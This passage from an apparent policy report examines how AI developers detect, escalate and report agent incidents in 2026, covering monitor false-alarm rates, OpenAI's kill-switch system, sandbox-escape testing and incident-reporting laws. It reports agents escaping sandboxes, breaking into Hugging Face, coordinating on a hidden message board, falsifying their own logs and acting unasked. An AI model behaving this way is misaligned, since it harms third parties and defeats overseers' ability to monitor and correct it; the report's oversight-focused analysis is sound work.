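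That figure probably exaggerates how much outsiders could help catch near misses. Incidents in a cloud service include outages and faulty responses, which paying customers notice quickly and have good reason to report. Most people have nothing to report after a near miss. The Philadelphia police, for example, never read the false homicide tip because their spam filter caught it. The study is better evidence about automated monitoring, which left a large gap even in a business that loses money when its service fails.

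Reports from outsiders matter most when an incident leaves small traces in many places. Sidhu and colleagues note that the developer, its cloud provider and the companies that build products on its model may each see only some of the signs. But an outsider who notices odd behaviour often can't tell whose agent is responsible, as the German wiki's moderator found. Developers could make reporting easier by labelling their agents' web traffic and publishing an address for complaints, although a label wouldn't help if an agent reached the internet by a route its developer didn't know about.

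### Twenty incidents in a million transcripts

When real incidents are rare, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has a million transcripts, 20 of which contain a real incident. Its detector catches 95% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts. It will flag 19 of the 20 incidents and about 10,000 harmless transcripts, so only about one flag in 530 is real. At ten minutes per flagged transcript, one person would need about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year, to read them all.

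A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.8% of the time and miss every incident. This makes it easier to understand, though not to excuse, why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed accurate alarms about faulty training tasks. People who have seen hundreds of false alarms in a row will expect the next one to be false too.

The company could improve the detector or add a second automated reviewer. In the last row below, the second reviewer passes on 90% of the real incidents it receives and 1% of the false alarms.

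| Method | Transcripts left for people to read | Real incidents among them | Real incidents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 10,019 | 19 | 1 |
| Detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 1,019 | 19 | 1 |
| Original detector and a second reviewer | 117 | 17 | 3 |

A perfect catch rate would add only one incident to the first row, while cutting false alarms by 90% would save about 1,500 hours of reading. Adding a second reviewer saves even more time but leads to two more missed incidents. OpenAI's series of automated checks involves the same tradeoff. The second reviewer saves less time if both reviewers make similar mistakes, because the second will then confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

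### From an alert to a halt order

Once an alert reaches a person, the result depends on triage (deciding which alerts are serious) and escalation to someone who can act. If reviewers in the example wrongly dismiss a third of the 19 genuine flags, they miss about six incidents, compared with the one the detector missed. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review becomes a formality when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

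A company can lose hours after a prompt alert, as OpenAI did in September 2026. A research model in training found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to OpenAI's account in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

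OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company has since introduced for stopping research jobs. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before it generates more output. If someone withdraws permission, output stops within 35 seconds, a delay that occurs because the software stores each permission briefly instead of checking for it every time. Output also stops if the central system breaks down, so a breakdown can't leave the models running with no way to stop them.

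CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor gives the order. OpenAI's other targets allow much more time. It is moving towards checking its most important training runs at least every 30 minutes. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem, and its pause rule for the most severe alerts allows them another 30. If every step took as long as the targets allow, the agent could continue for about 90 minutes, and Control Room's 35 seconds would be less than 1% of that.

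Ninety minutes would have been soon enough to limit the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first commands to administrator access across several clusters. It would have been too slow for the malicious package that one of Anthropic's models uploaded to PyPI, since 15 computers ran it within about an hour. Stopping a model also does not remove what it has already released, so the package would have stayed online until someone took it down.

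Control Room would be of little use if nobody knew who had the authority to act, so OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its central incident response plan. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff on call don't respond, whereas in September the run continued while people were unsure.

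### Testing the sandbox before an agent does

Containment tests look for the hazard before an agent does something wrong, rather than afterwards as alerts and reviews do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI also continually has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out of their sandboxes or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release.

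After the July attack, OpenAI cut many of the connections between its research systems and the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, in an earlier round of these tests OpenAI's testing agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service, each of which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since installed patches and tightened its network restrictions. Because logging is part of monitoring, a tool added to monitor a sandbox can also create a way out of it.

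These tests can show that a sandbox has a hole, but a failed escape attempt shows only that those models didn't find one in the time they had. OpenAI has to keep repeating the tests because its next models may be better at finding holes, and because engineers keep changing the systems around them.

### Would the monitors reveal a higher risk?

OpenAI's best published evidence for its new monitors is a replay of the July attack. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline puts agents back on the open internet three days before the break-in, so the 30 minutes are probably measured from a later escape, on 9 July. The replay also benefits from hindsight, as did OpenAI's earlier estimate. September's alert is stronger evidence in one respect, because nobody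 had planned the event, but it is a single case. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many of those interventions followed false alerts.

METR's October 2026 review raised the same problem at Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and they did not have the wider access that Anthropic announced for outside evaluators that month. They therefore assessed whether the report supported its conclusions, without inspecting the monitors. Their doubt does not show that Anthropic's monitors fail, and it is not evidence about OpenAI's.

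In the example of a million transcripts, a company could overlook an increase in risk. If real incidents tripled from 20 to 60, the detector would flag about 10,056 transcripts instead of 10,019. False alarms would typically vary by about 100 between batches, so nobody could see the change in the total. It would appear only in the number of confirmed incidents, which would rise from 19 to 57 if reviewers recognised them all. Poor triage can therefore hide a worsening trend as well as individual cases.

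To answer METR's doubt, a company could use planted incidents to test both its staff and its software, and publish how many each caught. OpenAI says it measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which is a useful start but doesn't test the staff. Models that suspect a test, or that act to avoid review, weaken all of these methods. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its risk report.

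### What to store, and the cost to privacy

An investigator who arrives months later needs more than the transcript. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping the technical context, such as how people used the system, what its agents did and how the agents' tasks or permissions changed. They also recommend keeping the organisational context, including the safeguards that were supposed to be in place, the risks managers had accepted and how staff could raise a concern. Kasneci and Kasneci would attach a record to every action an agent takes, showing the evidence the agent used, the signs of uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised the action.

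The incidents of 2026 suggest that investigators also need the exact model version and the configuration of the test environment, so they can rerun the event with one detail changed. To check the transcripts, they need network logs stored where agents can't alter them. When staff dismiss an alert, they should take a minute to write down why. Outsiders have no such note for OpenAI's decision of 27 June.

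When OpenAI's responders took the hijacked package service offline on 5 July, they kept its stored data. If they had wiped the service to get it running again, OpenAI might have lost much of the evidence of what agents had been doing there since April.

Companies also have to keep records for long enough. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it could still have found the homicide tip, which took 72 days to come to light, but not the January break-in or the visa applications of August 2025. Conversations among groups of agents are harder to reconstruct because they may be scattered across hundreds of transcripts. Sidhu and colleagues warn that agents' memory systems may not let investigators trace what happened. Shared job numbers and synchronised clocks would make the transcripts easier to link.

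Storing everything reduces privacy, and how much depends on the source. Transcripts of a company's own tests usually contain little about its customers, although an agent that breaks into another organisation may copy private data into them. Conversations with customers can include medical details, legal problems and trade secrets. False alarms reduce privacy further by sending harmless conversations to further review. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that would be about 10,000 out of every million. If an automated second reviewer discarded 99% of those, employees would read only about 100, but the second reviewer would still have examined all 10,000.

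To protect privacy, companies can replace names in monitoring records with codes or keep only totals. Codes give limited protection, because the remaining details may still identify someone. Totals are safer but much less useful to an investigator, who needs to know the order of events.

A reasonable compromise would be for a company to keep full records of tests and training for several years, delete most customer conversations much sooner, and hold a flagged conversation longer only if the suspected incident is serious. The company should also log who opens flagged conversations. Investigators would then have the weakest records of ordinary use, which they already know least about, and some customers would still object to any storage. A company should at least keep a list of what it chooses not to record. Such a list might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters sooner, because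 the logs were off too.

### Matching the layers to the four kinds of near miss

Nobody detected the agent that tried to break out through OpenAI's package service on 8 May. Automated review of its reasoning would plausibly have caught it, because the agent had spent a long time working out how to complete a task that was impossible without internet access. The attempt failed, so it left less evidence for network tools to detect. OpenAI now runs automated reasoning review on training as well as tests, at least for its more capable models.

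The responders on 27 June detected the near miss but misjudged it, so another detector would probably have added little. They needed better triage, which OpenAI's pause rule now partly provides for alerts that somebody classes as severe.

Central incident response is the best remedy for cases like the late May sighting, which apparently never reached the people responsible for security incidents. OpenAI's planned procedure lists unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate, so the team would have had a clear duty to report what it had seen.

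OpenAI responded to Hugging Face's public announcement of 16 July only as a customer would. It should have treated the announcement as a report from an affected outsider and searched its stored records. The address of OpenAI's package service was already in Hugging Face's records, so searching that service's logs for traffic to Hugging Face would probably have revealed the connection on 17 July, two days before agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research cluster.

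## Who must report a near miss, and who investigates it?

A company that catches its own near miss doesn't always tell other companies that could repeat it. In the autumn of 1974, a controller cleared a United Airlines crew for their approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude their chart gave only for a later part of the route, and narrowly missed the high ground in between. United learned of the mistake through its new internal reporting scheme and warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 interpreted the same clearance the same way and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

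### How aviation collects near misses

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had little reason to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which understood aircraft but had no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and has since received more than two million reports.

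A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of filing. After removing other identifying details, they can add the account to a database anyone can search. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

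Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence, as long as they filed within ten days and broke the rule unintentionally. The FAA can still put the violation on record, and the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Because reporting is voluntary, NASA can't tell from its database how often a given mistake happens. A rise in reports may only mean that more pilots are writing in. Accidents go to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel people to hand over evidence and publishes its findings.

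AI has no equivalent of either body. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the American standards agency, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. TWA's pilots needed information sharing, but the AI laws passed so far deal mostly with incident reporting.

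### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues set out in full. It covers four kinds of event:

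- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe

In California, an incident that causes no harm must be reported only if a model deceives its developer outside an evaluation designed to provoke deception. The state defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

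The EU AI Act instead uses the term "serious incident", which it defines in terms of harm that has already occurred. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
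| SB 53, California | One of the four critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in urgent cases | Only some deception of the developer |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | The same four | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a public safety authority in urgent cases | Only some deception of the developer |
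| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five for a serious cybersecurity breach | The European Commission's AI Office | Excluded |

A company could meet New York's or California's reporting requirement on a single page, without explaining the cause or attaching a transcript. New York's form will require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. California's list is much the same, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The EU code is more demanding and calls for updates every four weeks until an incident is resolved, then a final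 report within 60 days.

How officials share a report also limits its usefulness. California exempts these reports from its public records law, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office will be able to forward reports to other agencies and will publish an annual report from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An annual summary could reach another developer with the same fault many months too late.

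### The Hugging Face attack under these laws

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could have applied.

Whether that clause applies is less clear than Snow's answer suggests. OpenAI's agents had communicated through a hidden message board and falsified small parts of their own logs, but the public learned of the falsification on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing. The attack happened during an evaluation that OpenAI had designed to elicit hacking, but the exemption is for evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. A lawyer could still argue that the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated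 scorer, or that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because SB 1047 would have required reports when a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not the harm followed. New York copied SB 53's narrower definition in its RAISE Act, so the result there would probably have been the same as under SB 53.

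OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. A break-in at another company fits the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches better than it fits most of the harms listed in the Act. But GovAI points out that the EU rules did not require an outside investigation or oblige OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers.

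Stricter deadlines would have made little difference to the 2026 cases. California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip nine days after finding it, so even if SB 53 had covered the tip, a report on the same day would have been on time. The 72 days before Anthropic found the tip would not have counted toward the deadline. Other notifications took longer. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

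A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident even gives it a small reason not to look for one. The remedy is a duty to monitor as well as to report. OpenAI now wants California to impose one version of this duty, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Companies would have to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the homicide tip, which an agent sent through a form open to anyone.

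Compliance is also hard to check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If no incident so far has met the threshold, there would be no reports whether companies were following the law or ignoring it.

### Washington's voluntary definitions

On 16 October 2026, the American agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The document is voluntary but, unlike most of the laws, it covers near misses.

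Its central term is "control incident", or "SI control incident" in full, because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agent's actions must be "significant" and "uninstructed", and they must breach the limits its operator placed on the task or the safeguards that keep people in control. A control near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither requires harm to an outsider. If someone uses a malicious prompt to trick an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition.

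The document doesn't classify past cases, but its definitions appear to give these results for five events from 2026. The SB 53 column follows the reading that California officials applied to Hugging Face.

| Event | SB 53 | October practices |
|---|---|---|
| An agent at OpenAI looks for a way onto the internet and fails (8 May) | Not reportable | Near miss |
| Agents at OpenAI take over an internal service and scan the research network (26–27 June) | Not reportable | Control incident |
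| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip | Not reportable | Control incident, if "significant" |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company that it takes for its assigned target | Not reportable | Unclear, because its instructions were to attack |
| Claude Mythos Preview leaves its sandbox as told, then posts its exploit online unasked | Not reportable | The escape was instructed, but the posts were not |

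The case of Opus 4.7 shows that the word "uninstructed" makes the definition too narrow. A badly configured test can direct an agent at a real organisation, and the company could then argue that the agent was following instructions, even though the harm to the victim would be the same. A definition that also covered actions the operator had no authority to order would include such cases.

The practices cover evidence in much more detail than the state laws do. Companies should preserve model weights, test environments and tamper-resistant logs, and have people verify the key facts. Any AI models that help with the checking should come from a different family than the model under investigation. Before restarting, a company should replay the incident to confirm that its new controls would have caught it. It should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and then voluntarily share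 details of incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. TechRadar's contributor objects that the guidance is addressed to AI developers and offers victims little help in protecting themselves. The criticism is reasonable, but the practices do recommend a prompt notice with a timeline and transcripts, which would have helped several of those victims.

The White House is working on a second reporting channel. President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, and it soon declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The declaration seems to have been premature, since the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still considering mandatory reporting on 17 October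 (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). The task force's recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, has also raised the idea of independent auditors who would report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify and enforce (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

None of this was binding in early December 2026. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) noted on 4 December that the accord the heads of the leading AI companies signed with Trump in September is also voluntary. NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide to cover AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, but the guide will not create a duty to report.

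Several bills are before Congress. The best known is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Murphy announced on 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a liability bill with no reporting duty. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) still described the bill as a proposal on 9 November.

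Under the bill, a developer with a record of its agents probing a network would have a strong reason to fix the problem, because the record would prove the developer knew about it. But the developer would also have a reason not to create such records. Pairing the bill with protection for prompt reports would reduce that temptation.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from June 2026, comes closer to a rule for near misses. Developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about dangerous activity, including attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Commerce would have to inform congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours. OpenAI would plausibly have had to report its hidden message board if Commerce had designated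 the model. A narrower Senate bill would give the Pentagon's large AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief addresses both the states and the EU. The right-hand column below applies each recommendation to a case from 2026.

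| Recommendation | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's agent tried to get online in May, two months before the attack |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the serious break-ins happened in tests |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases | OpenAI set the terms for the investigators it invited |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent is responsible | A German wiki's moderator deleted agents' pages without knowing their source |
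| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic's logs were off for some conversations, along with its bioweapon filters |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Staff who saw agents online in late May had no outside body to tell in confidence |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them, and share the lessons | Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic found open internet connections in one contractor's test environments |

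Extending the law to training and evaluation would probably help the most, because companies test their strongest models with the fewest safeguards at those stages. Requiring companies to report near misses would have changed little in 2026 if the law had still exempted most testing.

Independent investigation is the most ambitious item. OpenAI let outsiders study its agents but excluded its own staff's decisions from the scope of their work, so no independent investigator examined why responders let the June test continue. An official body could have demanded the relevant messages. Aviation again offers a model, since the Safety Board investigates but doesn't set the rules, and the Department of Transportation must reply to its recommendations within 90 days.

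States are moving towards outside auditors instead. In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California has created a framework for independent verification bodies and a registry of AI auditors, with requirements for auditors starting in 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. An auditor usually checks whether a company follows its procedures, which is useful but different from reconstructing a particular incident. An auditor at OpenAI in June could have found the incident procedure in order without learning about the message board.

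None of the seven items fully solves the problem of models that anyone can download. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that the developer of such a model can't observe what happens on other people's computers. It cites University of Toronto researchers who used publicly available models to power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A duty to report therefore has to cover companies that run agents as well as those that train models. New York's system will accept reports from the public, which should help a little.

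### A flood of reports, lawsuits and leaks

Critics of near-miss reporting worry that it would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and banking supports their concern. American banks face penalties if they overlook a suspicious transaction, and they file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. AI companies could create the same problem by reporting every blocked request.

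The number of AI cases that deserve an individual report is much smaller. TechRadar's contributor counted about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and his broader tally exceeded 80. If a reporting law produced 100 serious cases a year and each took one investigator two weeks, five people could handle them all. Only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that Anthropic's search flagged recorded real incidents, so the law should require a report once the company has confirmed what happened, or after a short fixed period if it can't. The deadline would stop companies from using a slow review to avoid reporting.

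Routine cases still help show how often models test their limits, so companies could report them as quarterly totals, along with the number of runs, instead of one at a time.

Legal exposure is a harder problem. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law over the attack on Hugging Face, although another arm of the state had found the attack not serious enough to report. He called the incident "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI published a list of signals it had missed, and a lawyer who saw the company sued might well advise other companies to publish less.

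But Bonta also faults OpenAI for failing to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents, so withholding information carries legal risks too. Aviation's immunity suggests a reasonable boundary, because it protects people who report mistakes promptly but does not cover accidents. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI could have avoided a penalty for the network scan of 27 June by reporting it within ten days, but it would have remained fully liable for the attack in July. The law could also keep official investigators' reports out of damages suits, as American law does with the Safety Board's reports. Plaintiffs would then have to prove their case from the underlying evidence.

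A safe harbour for companies is a bigger concession than one for pilots. A pilot who reports a mistake risks their career, while a large AI company could report quickly to gain protection and then change nothing. GovAI's proposal for a trial scheme is therefore sensible, and protection could lapse if the company doesn't carry out the repair it promised. Matias and Zhang also note that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

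A full report could also help attackers, for example by explaining how agents escaped a sandbox. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that technical reports can stay confidential while public summaries cover the event's scope, consequences and repairs. California already tells officials to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before they pass a report on.

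But too much secrecy would repeat TWA's problem, with the warning kept inside a government office instead of an airline. NASA avoids this by removing names from reports, but that works less well in AI because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of companies with frontier models. Anyone reading a nameless report that agents in a hacking test had broken into a site hosting AI models would have identified OpenAI within minutes. A neutral host could still protect the individual engineers who report, and could send other developers only the part they need, such as a warning that agents are escaping through services that download software packages. Companies could exchange such warnings directly, but Hawley regards that kind of cooperation as collusion and opposes exempting it from antitrust law.

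### What public databases can see

Without a central system, the public depends on incident databases, which do little detecting themselves. Sidhu and colleagues write that the OECD's monitor collects cases from reputable news media, while the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also accept submissions from the public. The AI Incident Database keeps a leaderboard to encourage submissions.

Such a database can connect cases that reporters treated separately, but only after someone has published them. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent agent incidents from independent researchers, the companies whose systems agents had breached, government testers and the AI developers themselves. None of the six discoveries compared earlier, from the visa applications to the UK government's test, came from an incident database. The visa applications could not have appeared in one before autumn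 2026, because until then Anthropic didn't know about them and the State Department had no reason to announce that it had received incomplete forms.

The totals also reflect what interests journalists. A false tip about a murder makes a better story than an agent that fails to reach the internet, although the failed attempt may be more useful for predicting the next break-in. Using the databases to compare companies would also penalise those that publish the most. After its October report, for instance, Anthropic had more known incidents than a rival that had never searched its records.

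New laws may not improve the databases much. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests, so a database could include only what officials or the company chose to release from them. It would be more useful if state offices sent the databases short, standard entries once the security risk had passed. Each entry would give the date the event began, the date it was discovered, the safeguard that failed and how the company found out. Researchers could then calculate detection lags without seeing any transcripts.

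Voluntary reports will still matter for cases below any legal threshold. AISI's account of its own July incident is a good example. It described the choices that had made the incident possible, so other testers could check whether they had made the same ones. But AISI is a government body with no product to sell, and a company that depends on customers or investors has more to lose from such a report.

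### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors may learn about a near miss that a company would never have published. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff the kind of access its own employees have. It compared them to the examiners that American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

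In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly apt. Examiners work for the government, have a legal right to a bank's records, and can start a process that ends in a fine, but their findings on individual banks normally stay confidential. METR's staff can publish their findings, but their access depends on an agreement with the company they are examining.

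A redaction can also remove the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion itself. Readers of METR's October review, for instance, could not judge the withheld examples that counted against Anthropic's monitoring. Assessors can limit this problem by stating how much a company removed and whether the missing material would change their conclusions, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

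Delays are a greater threat to early warning. If an assessor found an open connection in a contractor's test environment and the company asked for 60 days to investigate, other developers might use the same contractor during that time. Assessors could agree with companies beforehand that they may immediately and privately warn anyone in immediate danger, whatever happens to the public report. METR is well placed to do this because it works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if its agreements with both companies allow it to use at OpenAI what it has learned at Anthropic.

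## Do recognised warnings change policy?

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best test so far of whether a recognised AI warning changes policy. OpenAI called it a warning shot, members of Congress from both parties demanded explanations, and a UN scientific panel devoted its first brief to it. By early December 2026, OpenAI had twice paused training and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no law in response.

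### Why a warning needs preparation

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think it is a mistake to hope for warning shots, even though they might seem to have the most to gain from one. They argue that people recognise a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would mean. For example, an AI system that runs intensive-care machines in many hospitals might decide that its patients would suffer less if they died, and kill several thousand of them. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a bad software update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the true cause, much of the public would have accepted another explanation or lost interest.

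On this view, the effect of an incident depends mainly on earlier work to explain the danger, draft a policy and organise support for it. The political scientist John Kingdon described policy-making in general in similar terms. In his account, major change becomes possible for brief periods when a problem is hard to ignore, a workable solution already exists and the politics are favourable.

Visible disruption also tends to influence policy more than technical seriousness does. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but not the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down anyway, and the resulting queues at petrol stations led the White House to intervene. The hackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 used more sophisticated methods, but power returned within hours and few people outside the security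 profession remember the attacks.

Optimists accept much of this but think the brief moments when policy can change are real and worth planning for. Campaigners who expect such a moment will keep a bill drafted and stay in touch with legislators who might introduce it. Optimists add that engineers can learn from an accident even if politicians ignore it, as air-crash investigators do. OpenAI's new monitoring supports this second point, since no law required the company to build it.

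### Which disasters led to treaties

Treaties are a hard test of whether a warning changes policy, because rival governments have to agree on what the warning means. Past crises that people often compare with AI had very different results.

| Event | What governments agreed | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty | The accident exposed gaps in American rules, which the United States could fix alone |
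| Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | The Montreal Protocol, in 1987 | A UN body had laid the groundwork, and manufacturers had substitutes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months, on notification and assistance | Fallout crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could draft the texts |
| SARS, 2003 | Stronger reporting rules, in 2005 | Governments could revise existing health regulations |
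| Fukushima, 2011 | A non-binding action plan | The Chernobyl conventions already existed |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | A pandemic treaty in 2025, without the United States | Governments disputed the virus's origin and put their own citizens first |

The cases suggest five conditions that make an agreement more likely: an existing international body with technical expertise, a clear cause, harm in several countries, governments with roughly similar interests, and a solution ready to use. Six famous cases can't show which of these matters most, because several usually occur together. The cases also understate the value of warnings that produce no treaty. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants and compare their results. After Chernobyl exploded seven years later, nuclear operators worldwide used that institute as the model for an international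 one.

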